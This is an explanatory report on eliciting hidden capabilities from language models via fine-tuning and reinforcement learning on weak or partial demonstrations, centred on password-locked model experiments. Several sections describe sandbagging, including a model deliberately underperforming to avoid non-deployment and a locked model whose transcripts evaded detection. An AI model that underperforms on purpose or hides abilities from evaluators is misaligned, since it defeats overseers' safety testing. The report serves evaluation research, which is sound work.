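# Eliciting strong capabilities from weak or partial demonstrations

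## Demonstrations, hidden ability and how recovery is measured

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Developers do it to build better products. Evaluators do it to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, before anyone decides how freely people may use it. A common method is to train the model a little further on demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair a prompt with an answer, and then test it. This works well enough when experts can write good answers. It is less clear what the method achieves when even the best available specialist or other model often gets the task wrong, which makes the demonstrations weak, or can handle only some subjects or steps, which makes them partial.

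Evaluators already face this limitation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, for which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score after such training could mean that the newer model lacks the skill or that it has learned to answer like its predecessor. Companies nonetheless treat this kind of training as part of testing a model. One safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists fine-tuning on the tested capability alongside better prompts and tools, and scales the effort to the resources of people who might misuse the model.

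### How the training works

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The writers of that text range from experts to people who are badly mistaken, and predicting it well requires some ability to write like either. A pretrained model can therefore often continue a prompt as an expert would or as a beginner would. Which it does depends on the prompt and on later training.

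Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on demonstrations. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each next token. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on exactly what the demonstrator wrote. Correctness does not appear in it anywhere, so a wrong answer, faithfully reproduced, counts as a success.

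In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better-scored answers more likely. RL needs no demonstrator, but it does need a way to recognise good answers and a model that sometimes produces them. In a forum post that accompanies the 2024 paper, Roger and Greenblatt stress that RL can only adjust the likelihood of behaviour the model has already sampled. Even poor demonstrations can therefore help, because they get the model to attempt the task.

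### Showing an ability and possessing it

A test score records what a model did on one occasion, under one prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues informally define terms for distinguishing this from what the model can do. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability, would lead the model to exhibit it. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if such a prompt exists but they do not know it.

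Their example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look up the answers. Without the requirement that prompts be reasonable, any model that can copy would count as having every ability whose answers fit into a prompt. It is still unclear whether a prompt with a page of grammar or ten translated words would be reasonable. The definition also excludes abilities that a short fine-tuning run would bring out but no prompt does, and these matter once users can fine-tune the model.

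Fine-tuning makes the dictionary problem worse. A long run on thousands of expert answers can teach a model something new, so a good score afterwards is poor evidence of what the model could do before. With weak demonstrations, where the demonstrator usually gets the answers wrong, the examples cannot have worked as a dictionary. A much higher score afterwards is therefore better evidence of prior ability than the same score after training on expert answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can sometimes piece together correct answers from bad data.

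One successful prompt shows that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts shows that it lacks one, since the next prompt might work. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a philosophical definition with the same consequence, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". ("Tries" implies nothing about what the model wants.) In practice, tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

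### Why an ability may stay hidden

Training may have hidden the ability without removing it. Researchers do this on purpose with password-locked models, which answer well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a weaker model otherwise. A dishonest developer could do the same to fool an auditor. It can also happen by accident, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways. Shallow "unlearning" can cover up dangerous knowledge instead of deleting it, and training against refusals can replace open refusals with bad answers that aren't presented as refusals.

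A model may also underperform deliberately. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical account of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematics and warned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It did worse than without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to do badly. Because the experimenters supplied both the goal and the threat, the result is evidence that a model can underperform deliberately, but much weaker evidence that models are inclined to. The term *sandbagging* covers both this case and the trained lock.

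It is hard to tell whether a particular wrong answer was deliberate. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second language model, after reading the whole transcript including the reasoning, finds that the model submitted a wrong answer on purpose. That rule depends on the reasoning revealing the intent, and a model trained to be locked may not reveal it. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, one team built a locked model, and another team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts despite considerable effort.

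Often an ability stays hidden because nobody has yet found the right prompt, output format or tools, not because the model is concealing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that cannot answer in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant understanding in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks for AI agents.

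An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do does not have to tell these causes apart. Taylor and colleagues distinguish elicitation, which recovers an ability regardless of what hid it, from detection, which tries to establish that a model was sandbagging. In their study, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also raised one harmless model's score on a test of science questions by 10 percentage points, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

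### Why copying might beat the original

Those demonstrations were correct and came from a stronger model. When the demonstrations are weak, SFT rewards copying the demonstrator's errors too, so it is unclear why the trained model should ever do better than the demonstrator. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that scores 60% and reaches 75% after training on the answers of a teacher that scores 70%. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this should not happen with unlimited training data, because a perfect fit to the weak answers would reproduce every mistake in them. Yet their strong models did outperform their weak supervisors, so an explanation has to involve training that stops short of perfect copying.

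One possible answer is that the errors are harder to copy than the task, since a mistake caused by another model's particular gaps may follow no simple rule. The other is that the examples only identify the task and prompt the model to attempt it, while the ability itself comes from pretraining.

Both can be true, and there is some evidence for each. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although the larger ones had more capacity to memorise them. That fits the idea that errors are hard to copy. Evidence for the other explanation comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained locked models on answers from the same weak model they imitate when locked. Accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks. Copying cannot account for that rise, although Greenblatt and colleagues treat it as spurious. *On the Mechanisms of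 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows, in simple mathematical models, that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and draw the hard ones from its own pretraining. This establishes that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of it happens in a language model.

The two answers lead to different predictions. If the model outperforms its demonstrator because the demonstrator's errors are hard to copy, more examples and longer training should eventually pull it down towards the demonstrator's level. A demonstrator whose errors follow an easily learned rule should also be a worse teacher than an equally inaccurate one whose errors don't. If the examples only prompt the model to try, a handful should be enough and their accuracy should hardly matter. Much would then depend on *salience*, meaning how readily training draws on an ability the model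 already represents.

### Measuring the recovery

Burns and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the share of the distance between the demonstrator's score and the model's full ability that training closes:

gap recovered = (trained score − demonstrator score) / (ceiling − demonstrator score).

The ceiling is a reference score for the full ability. For a locked model it is usually the score with the password. Burns and colleagues use the score of the same strong model after fine-tuning on correct answers. The gap recovered is 0 when the trained model only matches its demonstrator and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

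For example, a locked model might score 10% without its password and 70% with it, while the demonstrator scores 20%. After training on the demonstrator's answers, the model scores 45%. The gap recovered is (45 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 50%, using the demonstrator's score as the baseline. It is (45 − 10) / (70 − 10), or about 58%, if the baseline is the model's locked score.

The two figures describe the same model and differ only in their baseline. The locked baseline counts the climb from 10% to 20% as recovery, although plain imitation would achieve that anyway. A model that only learned to match the demonstrator would show a recovery of 17% on the locked baseline and 0% on the demonstrator's. Tests of whether a model can exceed its teacher should therefore use the demonstrator's baseline. The locked score is a fair baseline for measuring how far a method undoes a lock, but figures on the two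 baselines are not comparable. The demonstrator's baseline can also mislead when the demonstrator is worse than the locked model. With a demonstrator at 5%, the example model would show a recovery of 8% before any training. When the demonstrator is close to the ceiling, say at 65%, two points of noise in the model's score shift recovery by 40 percentage points. The raw scores are worth having in every case.

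The ceiling, here the score with the password, can be as unreliable as the baseline. For one of Taylor and colleagues' locked models, the password raised the score on a set of hacking challenges by 13 points, while training on a single correct example raised it by about 36. That is a recovery of nearly 280%, measured from the locked score. A share of a hidden ability can't exceed 100%, so training had brought out, or taught, more than the lock concealed.

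Researchers can usually calculate the gap recovered only in experiments, where they know the ceiling because they built the lock or have the correct answers. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model has only the score after training. The gap recovered is therefore a way to compare elicitation methods on models of known ability. How well a method's results carry over to an unfamiliar model depends on how closely that model resembles the ones in the experiments.

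### What "beyond the demonstrator" can mean

A positive gap recovered shows only that the trained model beat the demonstrator's *average* score, which it can do without solving any problem the demonstrator can't. Suppose a demonstrator solves each problem on 40% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails. Its score is 40%, but a model that always gave the demonstrator's most common answer would score close to 100%.

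A model trained on several demonstrators may beat their average and still fall short of the *best* of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states the stricter condition, beating the best demonstrator, as R(h) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ), where h is the trained model, f₁, f₂ and so on are the demonstrators, and R is the average score on the test questions. The condition comes from *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), in which a chess model sometimes played better than every player in its training data. A model can meet even this condition without giving a correct answer that no demonstrator could have given. Suppose a lawyer gets every legal question right and every cryptography question wrong, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 50% on an exam split evenly between the two subjects, and a model that learned law from the lawyer and cryptography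 from the cryptographer scores 100%.

A model that outperforms all its demonstrators did not necessarily have a hidden ability before training, either. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about as little as a fifth of the facts and wrong about the rest. The model answered over 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' correct answers agreed while their errors varied. The facts were fictional, so the model could not have learned any of them in pretraining.

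The strongest sense is the ability to do what no demonstrator can do. In Abreu and colleagues' version, a question requires combining facts held by different experts. One expert knows who wrote a certain book and another knows where that author was born, but neither knows both. Establishing this ability requires results for each problem rather than average scores, with enough attempts from each demonstrator to be confident that none of them ever succeeds. A model could pass that test and still score below its best demonstrator overall if it solved a few problems that no demonstrator can solve but failed easier ones. This is the sense that matters to an evaluator whose task is beyond every available person, but checking it may be impossible unless a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce.

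## Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers

Whether a model can exceed its demonstrator is easiest to study when the experimenter already knows what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' abilities behind a password, then tried to recover them without it. For weak demonstrations, they used answers from Llama-7B, a 2023 Meta model that did the tasks worse than the locked models did with their password. Training on these answers made the locked models better than Llama-7B but often left them far below their performance with the password, and more answers from Llama-7B did not make up the difference.

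### Building the lock

A locked model has two policies, or patterns of answering. It follows the *strong policy* when given the password and the *weak policy* otherwise. Both policies must exist before anyone can train a model to switch between them.

The strong policy usually comes from a capable pretrained model. For the two programming tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues first gave this model extra training on the task. The weak policy comes from a much less capable model, usually Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia to imitate the strong policy because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task. After fine-tuning, it gave the right kind of answer, but most of its answers were wrong. Similarly, an evaluator can often get someone to attempt a task but not to do it well.

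The researchers then took a fresh copy of the capable model and fine-tuned it on a mixed training set:

{(x, y) : y ~ weak policy} ∪ {(password + x + password, y) : y ~ strong policy}.

Here x is a problem, y is an answer drawn from the policy named, and ∪ joins the two sets. Every problem appears twice, once with a weak answer and once wrapped in the password with a strong answer. The model trains for eight passes through the set. The researchers draw new answers from both policies at the start of each pass, so the model learns how the weaker model tends to answer instead of just memorising one bad answer per problem.

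The password is the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" If the weak half of the set contained only bare problems, the model could learn to answer well whenever it saw any odd sentence around a problem. To prevent this, 80% of the weak examples have a decoy password where the real one would be. The decoys come from a list of about 40 that includes "Swordfish are the best fish", a string of chess moves and scraps of web text. A few are close to the real password in meaning, such as "Be careful when reading these questions". The other 20% of the weak examples have no added sentence.

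The lock resisted prompting reasonably well. On mathematics problems, Greenblatt and colleagues tried paraphrases of the password, two simple tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and prompts with one to ten worked examples. Only the password, or something very close to it, raised the score. They had made no special effort to make the lock resist such prompts, and they treat the result only as a sign that it is not extremely brittle.

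### Tasks, models and scores

In the main experiments, the model performs four tasks. It writes programs, solves mathematics problems from MATH that need written reasoning, and writes critiques explaining what is wrong with faulty programs. It also answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam on subjects from law to virology, without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | Problems | Model that gets the lock | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
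|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's answers |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's answers |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The answer key |

For MMLU, the answer key also serves as the strong policy. On every task, 10% of the problems are used to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong model, 30% to try to unlock it and 20% for the final test. An unlocked model therefore cannot get test problems right by remembering answers it saw earlier in the experiment. The score is the share of test problems the model gets right when it always writes its most probable next token, averaged over three training runs. The two programming tasks have only about 750 test problems each, so the choice of problems alone can shift a score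 near 40% by almost two points.

Judging by the axes of one graph, the locked models scored about 3% on MATH without the password and about 45% with it, and about 35% and 60% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the gap between guessing and the score with the password is narrower than on MATH, and the lock hides a smaller share of it.

Scoring is least certain for the critiques. A separate model represents each critique's meaning numerically, and a critique counts as valid if its representation is close enough to that of the reference critique. Greenblatt and colleagues set the threshold after labelling 50 critiques by hand, and they call the method imperfect.

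### What good demonstrations achieve

It takes very few correct demonstrations to undo the lock when the answers are long. Greenblatt and colleagues report that a single one is often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on such tasks, and that 512 are not much better than four. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the same experiments, Krasheninnikov (2024) reports that eight demonstrations recover most of the hidden score on MATH. An earlier forum post, *Password-locked models*, had claimed that a locked model can't look much weaker than it is after fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations. These results largely support that claim, as does the single-example recovery that Taylor and colleagues found in 2025.

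When the training set was a single demonstration, the model was trained on it at least 256 times. For small sets, the researchers chose the number of passes so that the model processed 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. Up to ten worked examples in a prompt left the model locked, so an evaluator who tries only prompting could easily miss an ability that brief training would reveal.

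Elicitation on MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Krasheninnikov attributes this to the format, in which each example supplies basically one token of information. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative and harder to memorise.

A simplified calculation helps explain why one long answer can do more than dozens of single-letter answers. Suppose that training only has to settle which of two stored policies the model follows when there is no password, and that the odds start at a million to one against the strong policy. If a correct solution has 200 tokens, and the strong policy gives each token 10% more probability than the weak policy does, the whole solution is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as probable under the strong policy. One example then changes the odds to 190 to 1 in the strong policy's favour. For a multiple-choice question, the answer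 is a single letter. If the strong policy gives the right letter a probability of 60% and the weak policy 35%, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.7, and it takes 26 examples to make the strong policy the more likely one. Fine-tuning does not choose between two policies this neatly, and the real number of examples for MMLU was larger.

With good demonstrations, the models came close to the ceiling on every task except code critiques, where a large gap remained. The strong policy for critiques had been trained to imitate the reference critiques and then trained further with a form of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues think the reference critiques alone could not teach the model to do as well. They also found that the locked model had trouble fitting those critiques, but came very close to the ceiling when trained on the strong policy's own critiques. Good demonstrations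 can therefore recover too little performance if they are written in a way that is hard for the model to reproduce. The reinforcement learning rewarded similarity to the reference critiques, which is also how the test measures validity, so some of the missing performance may be skill at matching the measure rather than at finding bugs.

The kind of lock made little difference. In one variant, the model gave good answers to mathematics problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish with the formulas in plain characters. A few good Spanish answers were enough to unlock it, although it had seen no good Spanish answers during locking. Replacing the weak model with others from several families also changed little. Models locked to produce random tokens recovered too, but needed slightly more examples. Good demonstrations from one part of a task, such as algebra, mostly unlocked the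 other parts.

### Training on Llama-7B's answers

The next experiment uses the same locked models, test problems and training method, but the training answers come from Llama-7B. Llama-7B has as many parameters as the locked models, so it is a weak demonstrator because of what it learned rather than its size.

The trained models scored higher than Llama-7B but lower than the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues describe the result as "often far from" the score with the password. Scores stayed low regardless of the number of demonstrations, up to about 500 on the three tasks with long answers and about 4,000 on MMLU. On the three long-answer tasks, good demonstrations stopped helping much well before 500.

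The researchers plot the scores but do not calculate the fraction of the gap recovered. Measured from Llama-7B's score, that fraction would be above 0, since the trained models beat Llama-7B, but often well below 1. It would be higher if measured from the locked model's starting score, especially on MATH, where that score is about 3%.

Scoring higher than Llama-7B surpasses the demonstrator only in the weakest sense. But random errors by Llama-7B probably explain little of the difference, because the test takes the most probable next token from every model. A higher score more likely reflects a difference in what the two models tend to write.

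The result may look slightly better than it is, because for each number of demonstrations the researchers tried three training lengths and reported the one with the highest average test score. This requires an answer key, so an evaluator testing for an ability that nobody can mark reliably could not do it and might stop training at a worse point.

A score reached after training on weak answers is therefore a lower bound, and the model's real ability may be much higher. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that their result weakens what Anthropic could infer from testing Claude 3 with an earlier Claude's demonstrations. In those tests, nobody had a password that would let them measure the model's full ability. The conclusion applies most strongly to low scores, because a model that does something dangerous after such training has shown that it can, regardless of who wrote the demonstrations.

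### Why the model ends above Llama-7B

Greenblatt and colleagues think the likely explanation is weak-to-strong generalization. Imitating Llama-7B completely, including its errors, may be too hard for the locked model.

The main experiment is evidence that the quality of demonstrations matters. If demonstrations merely prompted the model to attempt the task, a few answers from Llama-7B should have unlocked the models about as well as a few from GPT-4, but even hundreds of Llama-7B's answers did not work as well. However, GPT-4 and Llama-7B differ in style as well as accuracy, and the code critiques show that style can matter, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the shortfall comes from wrong answers.

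Imperfect copying could also explain the shortfall on code critiques. A model that copies its demonstrator imperfectly ends up between the demonstrator's way of answering and another that the model already had. It therefore loses some of the quality of a better demonstrator but also avoids some of the errors of a worse one.

The researchers also looked for *overshooting*, a temporary effect that is easy to confuse with ending above the demonstrator. Early in training, a model might become much more accurate because it has started trying, then decline as it learns to copy the demonstrator's errors. Overshoot is the height of the peak above the model's final accuracy, so a model can end well above its demonstrator without overshooting. Suppose the demonstrator scores 20%, and the model climbs to 32% before settling at 30%. The model ends ten points above the demonstrator but overshoots by only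 two.

Greenblatt and colleagues tracked accuracy during training on MATH and MMLU, using three models of middling ability as demonstrators (Llama-7B, Pythia-3B and Stable Zephyr 2B). Overshooting appeared only on MATH with Llama-7B as the demonstrator, and it was small.

Evaluators can therefore expect little benefit from trying to stop training after the hidden ability emerges but before the model learns the demonstrator's errors. The finding also makes it unlikely that the advantage over Llama-7B comes mainly from reporting the best of three training lengths, though this is less certain for MATH, where the small peak occurred.

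It is less clear what the missing peak implies about the cause. The errors may need far more training to learn, or the model may be unable to reproduce some of them at all. If they are just slow to learn, accuracy should eventually fall towards Llama-7B's level. These runs showed no large fall, but they were short, on the order of a thousand examples counting repeats, and no run of that length comes near perfect copying.

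### A lock that already contains the demonstrator

The researchers also trained some models with what they call an adversarial lock. These models learned three policies. Without a password they imitated the weak model, with password A they followed the strong policy, and with password B they imitated a middling model. The middling model's answers later served as the demonstrations, so the locked models had already learned to imitate the source of the demonstrations before being trained on them.

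Models with this lock matched the demonstrator's accuracy better and faster than models with the regular lock, and the small overshoot shrank slightly. This is the study's best evidence that models overshoot because the demonstrator's errors are hard to copy, since the overshoot shrank once that difficulty was removed. The evidence is indirect, because the extra training might have changed the model in other ways, and the test covered only two tasks.

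In terms of the earlier calculation, a regular locked model has two stored policies, and neither predicts Llama-7B's answers especially well. Training has to build a new policy, which draws partly on what the strong policy can do. The adversarial lock adds a third policy that predicts the demonstrations almost perfectly, so training can select that one, and the hidden ability contributes very little.

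An evaluator could face the same problem without any deliberate lock. If a new model has read a great deal of its predecessor's output, or of ordinary people's attempts at a task, it may already be able to imitate them closely. Demonstrations from those sources would then tend to bring out the imitation. In the code task, Roger and Greenblatt briefly tried making various kinds of poor answers more familiar to a model before locking it, and found very small effects. This is only weak evidence against the concern, because they describe the experiment as a simple version of the idea.

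### Wrong answers can loosen the lock

Training a locked model on the weak policy's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. It should have had no effect, because those answers offer the locked model nothing new. The researchers call this effect *weak sample unlocking*.

The effect depends on repetition. Training for a very long time on a few weak answers raised accuracy, and the final accuracy was higher than after training on many weak answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found the effect strongest with four times as many passes as they used for good demonstrations. This is odd, because a larger sample of weak answers should be at least as good a guide as a tiny one. One possibility is that even a wrong solution contains many sensible steps and phrases that the strong policy predicts better than the weak one does. Memorising them would then push the model slightly towards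 the strong policy, while a large and varied set of weak answers would train it to imitate the weak policy as a whole.

The researchers tried to remove the effect by strengthening the lock, but they found a robust remedy only for MMLU. They had first trained the MMLU model to reproduce another model's probabilities for all the answer options, which made it much more prone to weak sample unlocking. Training on only the correct letter fixed the problem, so they used the answer key as the strong policy for that task.

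Weak sample unlocking might explain some of the rise above Llama-7B when a few demonstrations are repeated many times. The effect fades with hundreds of demonstrations, so it is a poor explanation for those results, and it can explain only a small fraction of what good demonstrations achieve. Still, a gain of a few points after training on bad answers is easy to overinterpret, because it may come from a quirk of the lock that a model underperforming for some other reason would not share.

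The effect is of little practical use to an evaluator. Accuracy did not rise on two of the four tasks, even though the models had a great deal of hidden ability, so the absence of a rise does not show that a model lacks hidden ability. Where accuracy did rise, it remained far below the level reached with good demonstrations.

### How much weight the result can bear

The study dates from 2024, and its largest locked models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Its main comparison with weak demonstrations uses only one demonstrator. The overshooting test adds two more but measures something else. The study's best-supported finding is that fine-tuning the same model on the same task can work extremely well with good answers and fall well short with poor ones.

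How strongly the result counts against sandbagging depends on what demonstrations and feedback the evaluator has. In slides for a conference talk, Krasheninnikov considers the ease of unlocking moderate evidence against successful sandbagging on tasks for which the evaluator has good demonstrations. He considers the evidence weaker when the evaluator can only judge the model's answers and use reinforcement learning. He makes no similar claim for an evaluator who has only weak demonstrations and cannot judge answers.

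Larger models might do better or worse than these on weak demonstrations. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer errors, which suggests that a larger locked model would outperform Llama-7B by a wider margin after training. The adversarial lock suggests the opposite, if a larger model is also better at imitating a particular weak author. The result probably depends on how familiar the demonstrator's way of answering already is to the model. An evaluator can partly check this by measuring how much probability the model assigns to the demonstrations before any training.

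## Weak demonstrations followed by reward

Training on Llama-7B's answers alone left the locked models well short of their ceiling. An evaluator can do more if they can tell good answers from bad ones, even if nobody available can write a good one. For example, running a program against tests takes far less skill than writing the program. The weak demonstrations then only have to get the model started, and RL can improve on them.

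Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on the same locked models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without the password or any good demonstrations, the models regained most of their hidden accuracy on programming and code critiques. They did worse on MATH when the lock had taught them to imitate Pythia-1B, which performs very badly on MATH. The paper plots these results as curves without giving percentages.

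### Methods that repeat and a method that doesn't

The simplest method that worked was *expert iteration*. In each round, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems. The researchers kept the best 64, fine-tuned the model on them, and had the updated model write the next 640. They ran 50 rounds, which meant marking 32,000 answers. They also tried keeping 16 or 256 answers per round, but 64 worked best for the same amount of computation.

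With only two possible scores, "the best 64" often includes wrong answers. If 13 of the 640 answers are correct, all 13 go into the training set along with 51 wrong ones picked at random, so 20% of the training set is correct, compared with 2% of the model's answers. As long as fewer than one answer in ten is correct, selection makes correct answers ten times as common. A model that reproduced this mixture exactly would go from 2% to 20% in one round and to 100% in the next. Real training is much slower, but the gains still compound, because a better model produces more correct answers to select from in the next round.

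For comparison, Greenblatt and colleagues filtered the weak model's answers instead. Pythia-1B generated as many answers as in expert iteration, and the locked model trained on those that passed the same filter. This removes many of Pythia-1B's errors, but Pythia-1B never improves. If it gets 2% right, the filtered training set stays at 20% correct however long the process runs.

The researchers also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same problem. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, using an earlier copy of the model as the reference. In each of the iterated version's 12 rounds, the model writes two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trains on the pairs whose scores differ. Unlike expert iteration, which imitates wrong answers when correct ones are scarce, DPO never trains the model to imitate a wrong answer.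 However, the model learns nothing from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

Expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden accuracy on programming and critiques. Roger and Greenblatt treat the locked model's starting performance as equivalent to the quality of the poor demonstrations an evaluator could supply. Under that assumption, both methods made the model perform far better than its demonstrator. Training on Llama-7B's answers had often failed to do this.

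### How often the model has to get lucky

RL can start only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to one round of expert iteration. It also gives the average number of usable pairs in one round of DPO, which is 1,100 × 2p(1 − p).

| Success rate | Correct answers in 640 attempts, on average | Chance of at least one | Usable pairs in 1,100, on average |
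|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 6% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.64 | 47% | 2 |
| 2% | 12.8 | over 99.99% | 43 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than half the rounds of expert iteration begin with no correct answers. The model then trains on 64 wrong answers, which mostly reinforces what it already does. Any gain from a successful round may be too small to last through the next. At a success rate of 2%, every round has correct answers to train on.

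This explains the clearest failure, which was RL on models locked to produce random tokens. These models had essentially no chance of writing a working program, so there was nothing to reward during RL. A few good demonstrations, however, had unlocked such models.

The failure on MATH is harder to explain by scarcity alone. The locked models scored about 3% there, which would give around 19 correct answers per round. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute the poor result to a failure to find good solutions, which could still be true if many of the correct answers were lucky. MATH answers are often small whole numbers, so a muddled solution can reach the right one by accident, whereas a program is much less likely to pass its tests that way. Rewarding muddled solutions teaches the model to write more of them.

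Roger and Greenblatt conclude that the starting model has to be "really bad" for RL to fail. That may be too optimistic for other models. The weak policy had learned from the strong one, which gave RL occasional successes to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real model with a hidden ability may not produce even occasional successes, and if a model deliberately avoided good answers, RL would have nothing to reward. The programming task was also fairly easy to start on, because it included only problems that GPT-4 could solve and left out competition problems.

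### A few better demonstrations first

If the starting rate is the obstacle, an evaluator can try to raise it with demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is larger than Pythia-1B but still a poor demonstrator, and then ran RL. They found that fine-tuning first was very helpful and often led to high accuracy in fewer steps than RL alone.

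The demonstrations do not have to contain the final skill for this to work. In the table, raising the model's success rate from 0.1% to 2% still leaves it wrong on 98% of its attempts, but gives each round of expert iteration 20 times as many correct answers to train on. The remaining improvement comes from reward. A demonstrator who is usually wrong can therefore be very useful if imitating them produces occasional successes.

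*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same order of training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 7.9% after RL alone and 36.7% after SFT and then RL. On longer tasks made by joining GSM8K problems in pairs, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0% after RL alone and 42.7% after SFT and RL. Because the demonstrations were correct, some of these gains may come from what SFT taught and not just from a better starting point for RL.

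Greenblatt and colleagues found that SFT should stop earlier than accuracy on held-out problems would suggest, because the model that scores best after SFT is not the best starting point for RL.

This is probably because accuracy does not measure how varied a model's attempts are. Suppose one model always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the others, while another solves every problem on 3% of its attempts. The first model is more accurate, but RL cannot improve it on the other 95% of problems because it never earns a reward on them. The second model can improve on every problem. Long training on a few demonstrations tends to make a model more like the first, because it learns to write much the same thing every time.

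*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mismatch on a larger scale, in hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Training on the same demonstrations eight times rather than twice raised the score after SFT but lowered the score after RL. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts predicted its score after RL better. The demonstrations were good, so the study supports stopping SFT early more than it supports using weak demonstrators. An evaluator could sample many answers to each problem from several SFT checkpoints and start RL from the checkpoint that solves the most problems at least once.

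### When the marking is unreliable

So far the reward has been the same test that the researchers used to measure success, but an evaluator may have only a rough way to judge it. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this case by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to rate each program's correctness from 1 to 5. These graded scores sped up training at first, but accuracy eventually fell because the programs rated highest were not always correct.

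The researchers noticed the fall because they also ran the programs against tests. Without tests, an evaluator might mistake the rising ratings for recovered ability. Even a small set of problems with a trustworthy check would help, as long as the evaluator doesn't use it in the reward. Graded scores caused no such decline on critiques, where the reward and the final test both measure similarity to the reference critique.

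### Demonstrations that stop partway

Sometimes the model never succeeds, but someone can show it how to begin. Common RL methods have the model write several answers to a problem and compare each reward with the group's average. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the size and direction of the update depend on

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

If every answer fails, every reward is 0, so every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Giving the model the opening steps of a correct solution can make the rest easy enough that some attempts succeed.

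Amani and colleagues explain why this could help so much. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, it gets the whole solution right with probability pⁿ. With ten steps and p = 50%, that is 1 in 1,024. If the model receives the first nine steps, it succeeds half the time. Once it can do the last step reliably, training can hide the ninth as well, and so on back to the beginning, so the model solves ten easy search problems in a row instead of a single much harder one.

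The AdaBack method adjusts how much of a reference solution the model sees, separately for each problem. It shows the model part of the solution and scores several attempts to finish it. If the average reward is below a threshold, AdaBack shows more of the solution next time. Otherwise it shows less.

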